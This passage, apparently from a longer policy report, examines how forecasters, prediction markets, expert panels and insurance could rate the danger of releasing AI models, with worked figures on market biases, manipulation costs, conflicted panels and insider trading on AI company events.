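A contest between current human forecasters and AI bots also ended nearly level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so selecting the best forecasters matters for AI systems much as it does for people.

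Matching superforecasters does not necessarily mean beating a market. For each platform question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. Compared with the market price on the due date, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 platform questions that have resolved since the superforecasters answered them, their Brier score is 0.083 and the market's is 0.100. The superforecasters' advantage looks real but rests on few questions.

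For a newly built AI model, there may be no market price to start from. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models with and without the market price. Dominus gives their results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, also tested models without giving them market prices, using Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025. Four Claude models, which could not search for information, had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only a little better than the 0.216 they would have scored by giving every question the same average probability. The best forecasting systems should do better because they search for evidence and combine several models. But much of AI's success on market questions may depend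 on having prices from people who have already traded.

A danger rating is also a conditional forecast, since it predicts what will happen if a developer releases a model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first on a list of things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. For now, AI forecasters look like a cheap addition to a panel or a market on questions with plenty of public evidence, but an untested one on questions about catastrophe.

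### Five thousand forecasts

Replication is unusually convenient for testing forecasters. About half of the attempts succeed (49% of the 164 papers in SCORE's main replication study), so both outcomes are common. The organizers define success in advance by a statistical rule, and the results arrive on a schedule. Catastrophic harm from an AI model is rare and follows no schedule, and investigators may argue for years about its cause.

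Suppose the true chance of a certain disaster is 0.2% for each release. The share of correct answers, one of the two measures in SCORE, would then tell us as little as the Brier score does about rare events. Checking whether the 0.2% is right means waiting for some disasters to happen. To expect ten of them, we would need

$$N = \frac{10}{0.002} = 5{,}000$$

resolved forecasts. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as events get rarer, and how little 37 cases would reveal.

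| True probability | Forecasts needed to expect ten events | Chance of no events in 37 forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 100 | 2% |
| 2% | 500 | 47% |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 93% |

If developers released 50 models a year that were worth rating, 5,000 forecasts would take a century. Ten disasters among those 5,000 releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.37%, so a rater who was wrong by a factor of nearly two could go unnoticed. The forecasts would also do little to show whether a method can tell dangerous models from safe ones. With the same ten disasters, the interval around an AUC of 0.76 would run from about 0.59 to 0.93, slightly wider than the one from SCORE's 37 papers.

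Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each release were an independent test. The same criminals and defenders would be active after every release, and one new jailbreak might work against ten models in the same month.

Mistakes about causes would make the forecasts even harder to score. If investigators wrongly blamed one in 500 harmless releases for a disaster, they would record about ten false cases alongside the ten real ones. A perfectly calibrated panel or market would then appear to have understated the danger by half.

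Good results on ordinary questions can't fill this gap, because an average over many questions can look excellent even if the forecasts are badly wrong on the few that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The study found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

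The results of the replication studies apply better to questions about a model's abilities and safeguards, such as whether outside testers will get past the filters within 30 days, or whether beginners with the model will do better at a laboratory task than beginners without it. These questions resolve within months, and organizers can choose ones where either answer is plausible. They could give the same questions to a panel and a market before each major release. This would not test anyone's estimate of how many attackers there are or how much damage they would do. Judging by SCORE, detecting a difference in accuracy between the two methods would also take several hundred questions, but a few large developers could supply them within a couple of years at 50 questions per release.

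## Can a market price a rare disaster?

Nobody can check the price of a very rare disaster against outcomes within a useful time, so the case for trusting it rests on incentives. If the price is wrong, someone should be able to profit by correcting it. But for a harm with a 0.1% yearly chance, that profit can be smaller than the interest the same money would earn elsewhere, and for a harm that kills everyone there is no profit.

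### Few people bet on technical questions

Most of the money in prediction markets goes to sports, politics and cryptocurrency. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Of the $23.7 billion that buyers paid, 37% went to sports, 28% to politics and 25% to crypto. Technology, the closest category to AI, received 1.1%. The number of science markets opened on Polymarket grew about 58-fold in 2025, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure how much money they attracted.

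Trading on Kalshi is even more lopsided. The head of the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. The article also reports $25 million of trading on which laboratory will have the top AI model on a given date, but describes those markets as too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, so its head has an interest in the comparison, but the volume figures don't depend on that interest.

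The article concludes that the two big exchanges mostly serve their own traders. Its author sees evidence that public markets usefully monitor known dangers, but not that they detect new ones. The exchanges have hosted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with $3.8 billion of trading, and journalists often quote the prices. But a story has to be large already before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them put the chance of more than 35,000 German cases in the last week of December 2021 at 3%, and it resolved as Yes. One miss is weak evidence, since 3% events do happen. Stronger evidence is that the same writer had learned about COVID in February 2020, early enough to cancel a trip, from Metaculus, which has no trading.

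Rating a model's danger is mostly a detection problem. Before a release, the public may not know that the model exists, let alone that testers have found a way around its filters.

More money in these markets would probably make them more accurate. In the Asterisk analysis, markets that ran for at least 90 days were more accurate when people traded more on them, while shorter markets showed no clear relationship. Contracts on the harm from a model would usually run for about a year, and thin trading seems to reduce accuracy in markets of that length.

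### Four cents for a one-in-a-thousand risk

Lost interest can hold up the price of any contract with a long wait, but it distorts tiny probabilities most. Suppose a harm has a 0.1% chance of happening within a year, the exchange pays no interest, and money earns 4% elsewhere. A No contract is then worth

$$\frac{0.999}{1.04} \approx \$0.961$$

today, so nobody gains by buying one while Yes costs less than 3.9 cents. The Yes price can therefore stay about forty times too high although every careful trader knows it is wrong.

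More generally, with a true probability $p$, an interest rate $r$ and $T$ years to wait, nobody gains by betting against a Yes price below

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}$$

For a one-year contract at 4%, that gives these ceilings:

| True probability | Highest Yes price that can go uncorrected |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.8 cents |
| 0.1% | 3.9 cents |
| 1% | 4.8 cents |
| 10% | 13.5 cents |

A tenfold increase in danger, from 0.1% to 1%, raises the price ceiling by less than a cent. The price might settle well below the ceiling, so an observer who sees a contract at 3 cents can't tell whether the danger is 3%, 0.1% or zero. When the danger is 10%, the distortion is much less serious, because the price can be too high by only about a third.

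Polymarket's yearly contracts on whether Jesus Christ will return are close to an experiment on this question. Few traders expect a Yes, and little news could change their minds. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people staked $3.3 million on the 2025 contract. The 5.5% gain went to those who bought No when the Yes price peaked in spring, according to Parry's *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (2026). The 2026 contract has drawn over $70 million of trading, and its Yes price has been between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year.

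*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, a post on an online forum, suggests that people who buy Yes are betting that other traders will need cash. If No holders want their money back early for a more exciting bet, they have to sell, which raises the Yes price. By that reasoning, even a contract certain to resolve as No would trade above zero. Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket* gave a different reason for a rise in February, when the Yes price went from under 2 cents to about 4. It attributed the rise to a second market on whether the first would go above 5%. People who had bet Yes in the second market had a motive to buy Yes in the first.

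Exchanges can shrink the problem by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and positions to customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* lists a 4% holding reward for eligible markets only, which Polymarket says is meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate". If a trader could earn 4% elsewhere and gets 3.5% on the exchange, she gives up half a percentage point by holding No. The ceiling for the 0.1% harm then falls from 3.9 cents to about 0.6 cents. If the two rates match, it falls to the correct price of 0.1 cents.

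That is a big improvement, but both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so someone who buys a three-year contract doesn't know what she will earn on it. She may also want extra return for the risk that the exchange itself fails. Price increments can also be too coarse for rare harms. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes Kalshi contracts that traded only in whole cents from 1 to 99. The lowest of those prices is ten times too high for a harm with a 0.1% probability.

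### Overpriced long shots

People also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favorite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues studied more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. All the prices came from the last ten days before a market closed, so the interest buyers gave up by holding the contracts can explain very little of the bias. When the sample was divided into fifths by trading volume, the bias appeared in every fifth, including the most heavily traded.

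A small error in belief can produce losses this large. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the data, the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. If the true probability is 15%, the average belief is about 18%, which is a small error. If it is 0.1%, the average belief is 4.6%. They fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, so the 4.6% shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how a mild bias can produce an error much larger than a very small risk itself.

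Could we simply measure the bias and subtract it? The larger Polymarket study suggests that we don't know how much to subtract. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the average return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways:

| What gets equal weight | Average return | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every dollar | −19% | −47% to +8% |
| Every contract | −6% | −8% to −4% |
| Every group of related contracts | +4% | +1% to +7% |

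The sign flips because groups with many contracts, and groups that attract a lot of long-shot money, tend to have worse returns. Returns also vary by topic. When every dollar is weighted equally, cheap contracts lost 46% in politics and gained 25% in weather. Technology contracts lost about 20% under both methods that the study reports by topic, though the dollar-weighted interval includes zero.

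If a contract on a model's danger trades at 4 cents and buyers of such contracts lose 60% on average, as on Kalshi, the true chance is about 1.6%. With an average loss of 19% it is 3.2%, and with an average gain of 4% it is 4.2%. A regulator with a 2% limit would find the model below the limit on the first estimate and above it on the other two.

The study also measures errors in percentage points. On average, purchases below 10 cents were off by about 0.2 points in one direction or the other, depending on the weighting. That is excellent accuracy for a contract at 8 cents, but the same error would be twice the probability of a harm with a 0.1% chance.

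Professional traders could in principle remove the bias, but Bürgi and colleagues give some reasons why they haven't. Half of the Kalshi contracts had attracted less than $9,000 in total, too little to interest a large investor. The bets are also risky. Traders who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. Trading costs also rise at the extremes. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found much wider gaps between buying and selling prices for unlikely outcomes on Polymarket.

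### When no winner can collect

A trader who bets on human extinction can't collect if she is right, so a Yes contract is worth nothing to her whether she puts the chance at 0.1% or 50%. A No contract pays in every future in which she is alive to spend the money, so she should sell Yes at any price above zero. A commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post that proposes large markets on AI risk, makes this objection and adds that people reason "if I'm wrong I'm dead" even when they bet for points.

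Traders may doubt that they would be paid in usable money even after a disaster well short of extinction. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the exchange might be closed, or a dollar might buy very little. If traders put the chance of such a disaster at 2% but expect usable payment in only half of those cases, they will pay about 1 cent for a contract that pays $1. Doubt about payment lowers the price, whereas lost interest and the taste for long shots raise it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and an outsider cannot tell which is larger.

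### Paying people to trade

The most direct remedy for a thin market is to pay for trading. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin and colleagues propose that AI companies, other large technology firms or philanthropists sponsor contracts. The sponsor puts money into a pool instead of betting, and the exchange shares the pool among traders who post large offers or offers close to the current price. Other people then have someone to trade with, which makes it worthwhile for them to research the question. Fradkin and colleagues don't know how much money this would take.

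Fradkin and the economist Ezra Karger have since asked for $250,000 to find out. Manifund's *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts* describes a four-month pilot to design contracts and estimate subsidies, with a full project likely to cost around $10 million. They list several ways the project could fail. For example, people may not trade even when paid, and traders may be unable to build models that beat other forecasts.

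Sponsorship can make a market deeper. On February 17, 2026, someone spent about $70,000 sponsoring the Polymarket contract on Christ's return. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, a case study by Telonex, a company that sells market data, found that the amount on offer at the best prices then rose more than 23-fold, and that it took about eight times as much money to push the price up by a cent. The share of sampled moments at which a trader could have bought $100,000 of Yes contracts rose from 4% to 100%.

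A Yes contract still cost around 3 or 4 cents, which was far too high. The sponsor had paid for a deep market, but more offers on both sides don't compensate No holders for the interest they give up. Fradkin and colleagues want contracts on employment and wages, where this matters less because the probabilities are mostly moderate.

Buying useful liquidity also gets much more expensive as the event gets rarer. Suppose a sponsor funds an automated market maker of the kind Hanson designed, and wants anyone who discovers that the risk is double the current price to expect a $1,000 profit from correcting the price. The sponsor must be ready to lose about $52,000 if the correction is from 10% to 20%, but about $17.9 million if it is from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is more than Fradkin and Karger's entire project cost. It would lose that much only if the harm happened, but it would have to set the money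 aside either way.

Traders have less incentive to correct the price downwards. In the same $17.9 million market, a trader who learned that the risk was 0.1% rather than 0.2% would need to tie up about $1.8 million for a year, for an expected profit of around $800. That money would earn $72,000 elsewhere at 4% interest. The price would therefore hardly ever reflect good news about a model's safety unless the exchange paid traders interest at close to the market rate.

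### Betting on smaller events

Another remedy is to trade contracts on precursors, smaller events that would probably come before a catastrophe, instead of on the catastrophe itself. An AI-assisted cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage is far more likely than one that does $1 trillion, and traders who bet correctly could certainly collect their winnings.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes tying money for defence to such events. A donor might promise to release $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage, or earlier, once a trusted forecast of that attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. The donor doesn't have to believe in the threat to make the promise. The author, who works at Sentinel, which watches for signs of large catastrophes, also imagines 100 AI questions on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each,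 but doubts that this is the most efficient use of $100 million.

To turn a precursor's price into a rating for the catastrophe, someone has to supply the link between them. If the catastrophe can't happen without the precursor, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{precursor}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{precursor})$$

A market can do a decent job of pricing a precursor event that has a 10% chance of happening. If the chance of that event leading to the catastrophe is 1%, the rating is 0.1%. But the 1% probably has to come from an expert panel, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the rating will be too.

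A ladder of contracts on increasingly costly attacks would reduce the guesswork. Suppose traders price a $1 billion attack at 10 cents and a $10 billion attack at 2 cents. If the chance keeps falling fivefold with each step, a $100 billion attack has a 0.4% chance. If the $10 billion contract traded at 1 cent instead, the chance would fall tenfold with each step, to 0.1%. That one-cent difference changes the result by a factor of four, and forgone interest or traders' taste for long shots can produce an error that large at that price.

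Smaller attacks may also be a poor guide to the odds of larger ones. After a $1 billion attack, companies and governments would spend more on defence, which could make a larger attack less likely than past patterns suggest. The post warns that attackers may choose whatever nobody prepared for, so a disaster might have no precursor that anyone had thought to write a contract on.

### Predicting the other group's forecast

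Reciprocal scoring avoids both the long wait and the unpayable bet. The organizers split forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. They can pay as soon as both groups have answered, whatever happens later. The method rewards a panel and involves no trading. The 2022 tournament on existential risk used it for questions about the years after 2030.

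In theory, a forecaster who expects the other group to think hard and answer sincerely does best by working out what a careful person would conclude, and the easiest way to do that is to think about the question. But the payments don't depend on the truth, so forecasters who share a blind spot can still earn the maximum score. If everyone expects the others to give a conventional answer of 1%, everyone does best by saying 1%.

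Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's estimate, which is a problem for rating AI models when only one group has seen the test results. Suppose a tester has seen a model's filters fail and believes the chance of harm is 3%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen the results, to say 0.5%. She earns more by answering 0.5% and leaving out what she knows. In a prediction market she would at least have a financial reason to act on it. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions where both groups have the same evidence, such as a published safety report.

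### What an insurance premium measures

Insurance, a much older market for rare losses, avoids some of these difficulties. A hospital is willing to pay more than its expected loss for cover because a large claim could ruin it, so nobody has to find a gambler to take the other side. The insurer invests the premiums until it has to pay claims.

An underwriter (the person who sets an insurer's terms) prices cover for one AI deployment by estimating how often claims will come and how large they will be, then adding the insurer's costs and a charge for uncertainty. In a hypothetical case, a hospital chain uses a model to answer patients' messages, and the underwriter estimates a 2% chance each year of a $3 million claim.

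| Part of the premium | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Expected claims (2% of $3 million) | $60,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty (a tenth of the $420,000 standard deviation) | $42,000 |
| Costs and profit | $30,000 |
| Total | $132,000 |

The premium is 4.4% of the payout, more than twice the underwriter's estimate of the risk. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell how much of it reflects the danger and how much reflects other charges. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) use the same kind of adjustment in reverse to value AI investments, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the expected return.

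The 2% depends on the deployment as much as on the model. A sensible underwriter would ask whether a nurse checks the answers, what the filters block and what the hospital's contract with the developer says about blame. That makes a premium closer to a danger rating than most Polymarket contracts are. Premiums and terms can also change behaviour. Tomei and colleagues point to cyber insurers, which charge customers less if they have good security and turn away those without it, and to commercial building owners who fitted new roofs to get better terms.

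AI is harder to insure than roofs, partly because so many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies like the hospital's. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 20 a year and will rarely get more than 30, so its $132 million in premiums easily covers them. If all 1,000 customers use one model and an update breaks it, the claims could reach $3 billion in a week. Tomei and colleagues call such cascading failures a major obstacle, along with the models' opacity and uncertainty about who is legally liable.

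Some AI losses may already fall under existing policies for professional mistakes, cyber incidents, media liability or employment disputes, even if the insurer didn't have AI in mind. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has also sold cover for AI systems that underperform. But since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion is a poor danger rating, since an insurer may exclude AI because it thinks the risk is high or because it can't estimate the risk.

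### Policy limits and nuclear power

Every policy has a limit, and the premium carries almost no information about losses above it. Suppose two invented deployments are each insured up to $3 million. Both have a 2% yearly chance of a $3 million loss, and the second also has a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is $60,000 a year for the first and about $10 million for the second. But the insurer pays at most $3 million, so its expected claims rise only from $60,000 to $63,000. The second deployment is nearly 170 times as dangerous but would cost about 5% more to insure, before the other charges.

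Raising the limit helps only up to the value of the developer's assets. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that in court, so it has little reason to buy cover beyond that amount, however much damage its model might do.

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, operators of large US plants buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law shields the industry from liability above that amount, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. By comparison, the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion.

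A government can make a disastrous technology insurable by capping what its owners must pay, but the premiums then price only the losses below the cap. The shared layer is the more promising part for AI. Each reactor owner has money at stake in the safety of every other reactor, and a similar pool would give AI developers a reason to examine one another's releases. The comparison is limited because reactors are fairly similar machines that usually fail one at a time, and regulators have inspected them for decades, whereas a flaw in one AI model exists in every copy at once.

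### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can pass losses above a certain size to investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. Investors put up, say, $100 million, which is held in safe assets for the life of the bond. Each year they receive the interest plus a premium from the insurer. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the $100 million. Because the money earns interest, a catastrophe bond avoids the problem that keeps Yes prices near 4 cents. The full payout is also set aside from the start, so the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay.

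The extra premium investors demand puts a price on the disaster, but like an insurance premium, it reflects more than the chance of a payout. If that chance is 1% a year, investors might demand 3% to take the risk, and only someone with a separate estimate of the chance could tell how much of the 3% is due to the danger.

Tomei and colleagues suggest that AI incidents on a societal scale could prompt a market in catastrophe bonds, which would spread losses beyond the insurance industry and provide money quickly after a disaster. They do not offer a detailed design. The trigger would be the hardest part to write. Many catastrophe bonds pay when a measurement, such as wind speed, passes a set level, so nobody has to add up the damage first. Such a measurement can be a poor guide to the actual losses, and Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, when a faulty security update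 crashed computers around the world, as an example. A bond that paid whenever total cyber losses passed $50 billion would, like a contract on the FBI's figures, avoid the need to establish a cause, but it would not rate any particular model. If the trigger named a single model, investors with $100 million at stake would have a strong incentive to argue that something else had caused the damage.

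## Who can distort the rating, and who holds the private facts?

A developer gains from a low danger rating, because a high one can delay a release or force the company to pay for more safeguards. Rivals and investors who have bet against its shares gain from a high rating. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $2 billion a week, so even a short delay could cost either of them many millions of dollars.

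The developer's staff also hold most of the facts a rating depends on. They have seen the test results and know how often the filters fail. Outsiders can learn these facts from insiders' trades in a market, while a panel has to ask for them, usually from the company it is judging.

### How long a false price lasts

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether traders correct a price that someone has moved for no good reason. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5, and in the last they did nothing. This opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed.

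| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Most of the early correction came in the first week, and more than half of the distortion remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to many traders treating the price as evidence. A trader who would have estimated 10% sees a price of 15%, supposes that others know something, and settles on 12%. In their simulations, traders who rely entirely on the price never correct it.

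After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the push to the price in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They had reversed 47% where the same question appeared on Metaculus and 23% elsewhere. Either difference could be chance, but both fit the explanation that pushes last because traders trust the price. A trader who can look up an independent forecast has less reason to trust it. If so, publishing a panel's estimate next to a market's price might be an easy defence against manipulation.

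The average market in the experiment had 27 traders. Manifold's market on whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 model had 36 when the company launched Claude Opus 4, so the results probably carry over well to similar markets. Moving a price also cost at most 200 mana, then worth $2 in donations to charity, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where it would have cost more.

They repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, and moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again stayed distorted after the bets, although the distortion seemed to fade faster. They could follow the prices for only about a week.

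The experiment may understate what a determined manipulator could do, since Rasooly and Rozzi made a single bet in each market and never defended it. But a small push looks plausible to other traders, who might be suspicious of a jump from 5% to 40%. Nobody has run the same test on markets worth millions of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer there, because it would cost more to undo.

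### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Robin Hanson, who designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, and the economist Ryan Oprea concluded in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) that a manipulator can make the market price more accurate than it would otherwise have been. A manipulator buys at bad prices, and whoever trades against him collects the difference. Traders who know that someone may be distorting the price therefore have more to gain from finding out the truth, so more of them do the research.

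Laboratory experiments give this argument some support. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some participants in an experimental market to push the price up. The other participants knew this might be happening and adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market was as accurate as before. But in Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), manipulators with plenty of money and a strong motive ruined the price as a forecast and misled the people who relied on it.

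Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found that decision-makers who suspected manipulation in a market made too little use of its prices, even when nobody was manipulating it. A developer that wanted regulators to ignore an alarming price might only need to suggest that a rival had traded to push it up.

Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory traders are typically students betting on simple matters such as the number of balls in an urn. The experimenters usually give each student some useful information about the answer. In a market on whether a new model's filters will hold, perhaps nobody outside the company has any. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders who can discover the truth and can afford to act on it. The slow correction on Manifold suggests that small markets often have few such traders.

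### The cost of hiding a 5% risk

Suppose a harm has a 5% chance of happening, and a market that uses the logarithmic rule with $b$ = $1,000 prices it correctly at 5 cents. Someone who wants the model to look safe buys No contracts until the Yes price falls to 1 cent. She pays $1,609 for 1,651 contracts. If the harm doesn't happen, she makes a profit of $41.24, and if it does, she loses the whole $1,609. On average she loses

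$$0.05 \times \$1{,}609.44 - 0.95 \times \$41.24 \approx \$41.29$$

(The figures $41.24 and $41.29 are close by coincidence.) If she has the money to put up, a false price that makes the model look five times safer therefore costs her about $41, not $1,609.

An honest trader who pushes the price back to 5 cents makes the opposite trade and expects to earn the same $41.29. That would hardly pay for an hour of research into whether the risk is really 5%.

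The same reasoning works for any prices. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, write a trader's payoff under a market scoring rule as the score of the price she leaves minus the score of the price she found. Under the logarithmic rule, that score is $b$ times the logarithm of the probability the market gave to whatever then happened. Someone who moves a price from the true probability $p$ to a false one $r$ gives up $b\ln(p/r)$ if the harm happens and $b\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$ if it doesn't. One of these is negative, which means a gain. Weighting each by its true chance gives the expected loss:

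$$b\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\,\right] = b \times D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how wrong it is to believe $r$ when $p$ is correct. It is zero when the two are equal and rises slowly at first as they move apart. Moving the price from 5 cents to 4 costs only $1.21 in expectation, and would be enough to get under a regulator's limit of 4.5%.

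The direction of the lie matters as well. For rare harms, exaggerating is much easier than hiding:

| | Hiding a 5% risk | Exaggerating a 1% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price moves | 5 cents to 1 cent | 1 cent to 5 cents |
| Manipulator puts up | $1,609 | $41 |
| Manipulator's expected loss | $41 | $25 |
| Honest trader must put up to correct it | $41 | $1,609 |

An honest trader who tied up $1,609 for a year to correct the exaggeration would forgo $64 in interest, at 4%, for an expected profit of $25. Few people would do this unless the exchange paid interest. A rival could therefore make a safe model look dangerous for a small sum, and the false price might last for months. The developer's lie would cost more, and anyone with $41 and the right information could correct it.

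A sponsor can raise the cost of manipulation by choosing a larger $b$. For hiding the 5% risk to cost a developer an expected $10 million, $b$ would have to be about $242 million. A sponsor who opened the market at 5 cents could then lose up to $726 million if the harm happened. Attracting more informed traders is cheaper, because a manipulator has to pay again each time someone corrects the price. But traders can't easily become informed when a developer keeps its test results secret.

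### Choosing and paying the panel

A developer that helps choose a panel's members can distort the rating without buying anything, by leaving out the most worried expert. In the earlier example of five experts, the arithmetic mean was 5.3%, above the developer's 2% limit. Without the expert who said 20%, the mean is 1.65% and the developer may release the model.

Dishonest members can distort the rating in either direction. If the expert who believes 1% secretly works for a rival and says 100%, the mean rises to 25%. The median is safer, because three of the five experts would have to lie to push it beyond every honest answer. The case for the arithmetic mean is weaker if some members may be lying, and a panel that uses it has more need to screen members for conflicts of interest.

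*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by the outside experts who advise the US drug regulator. Members with no financial ties voted in favour of a company's product 52% of the time. The figure was 63% for members with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and no competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. The study can't prove that money changed the votes, because companies may hire experts who already like their products.

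*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives stronger evidence about cause. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

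A regulator could pay AI evaluators from a central fund in the same way. Assigning them at random is harder because few organizations can test the most advanced models. Rechecking their ratings is harder still, because nobody can remeasure the chance of a catastrophe the way an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. A biased danger rating could therefore go uncorrected for longer than a false pollution report.

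Some pressure on a panel comes from employment rather than fees. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are senior staff whose careers depend on the company. The Delphi method's anonymous rounds would help members disagree with more senior colleagues, but wouldn't remove their shared dependence on the company.

### Betting on company secrets

Early in 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on Polymarket and similar sites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report on the case. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

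The same report covers an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in total on the right outcome. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive in November 2023, and never bet again. Unusual Whales judged the trades by each account's age and history and the size of the bet, so some of the flagged traders may have been new users who guessed correctly.

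In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. By then, more technology companies were extending their insider trading rules to cover prediction markets.

Kalshi's rules also forbid trading on important non-public information. Such bans are hard to enforce. Polymarket's trading ledger is public, but it identifies traders by account address instead of name, and an employee can pass a tip to a friend.

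*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short forum post, argues that markets on AI companies would help the public by drawing private information out of insiders. If an employee knows that a model's filters fail and buys Yes, the price rises and outsiders learn that something may be wrong. The post also lists drawbacks: some information is dangerous to leak, people may behave differently if they expect leaks, and AI companies' staff could become even richer by trading on what they know.

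Insiders can also be slow to reveal what they know. In May 2023, AI researchers were preparing a public statement on the risk of human extinction, and a Manifold user who knew about it opened a market on whether such a statement would appear by the end of the month. Other insiders bought Yes. Several agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply, and some filled the comments with jokes that made the market look like a prank. Outsiders learned that something was coming, but the price stayed near 50% until shortly before the statement was published.

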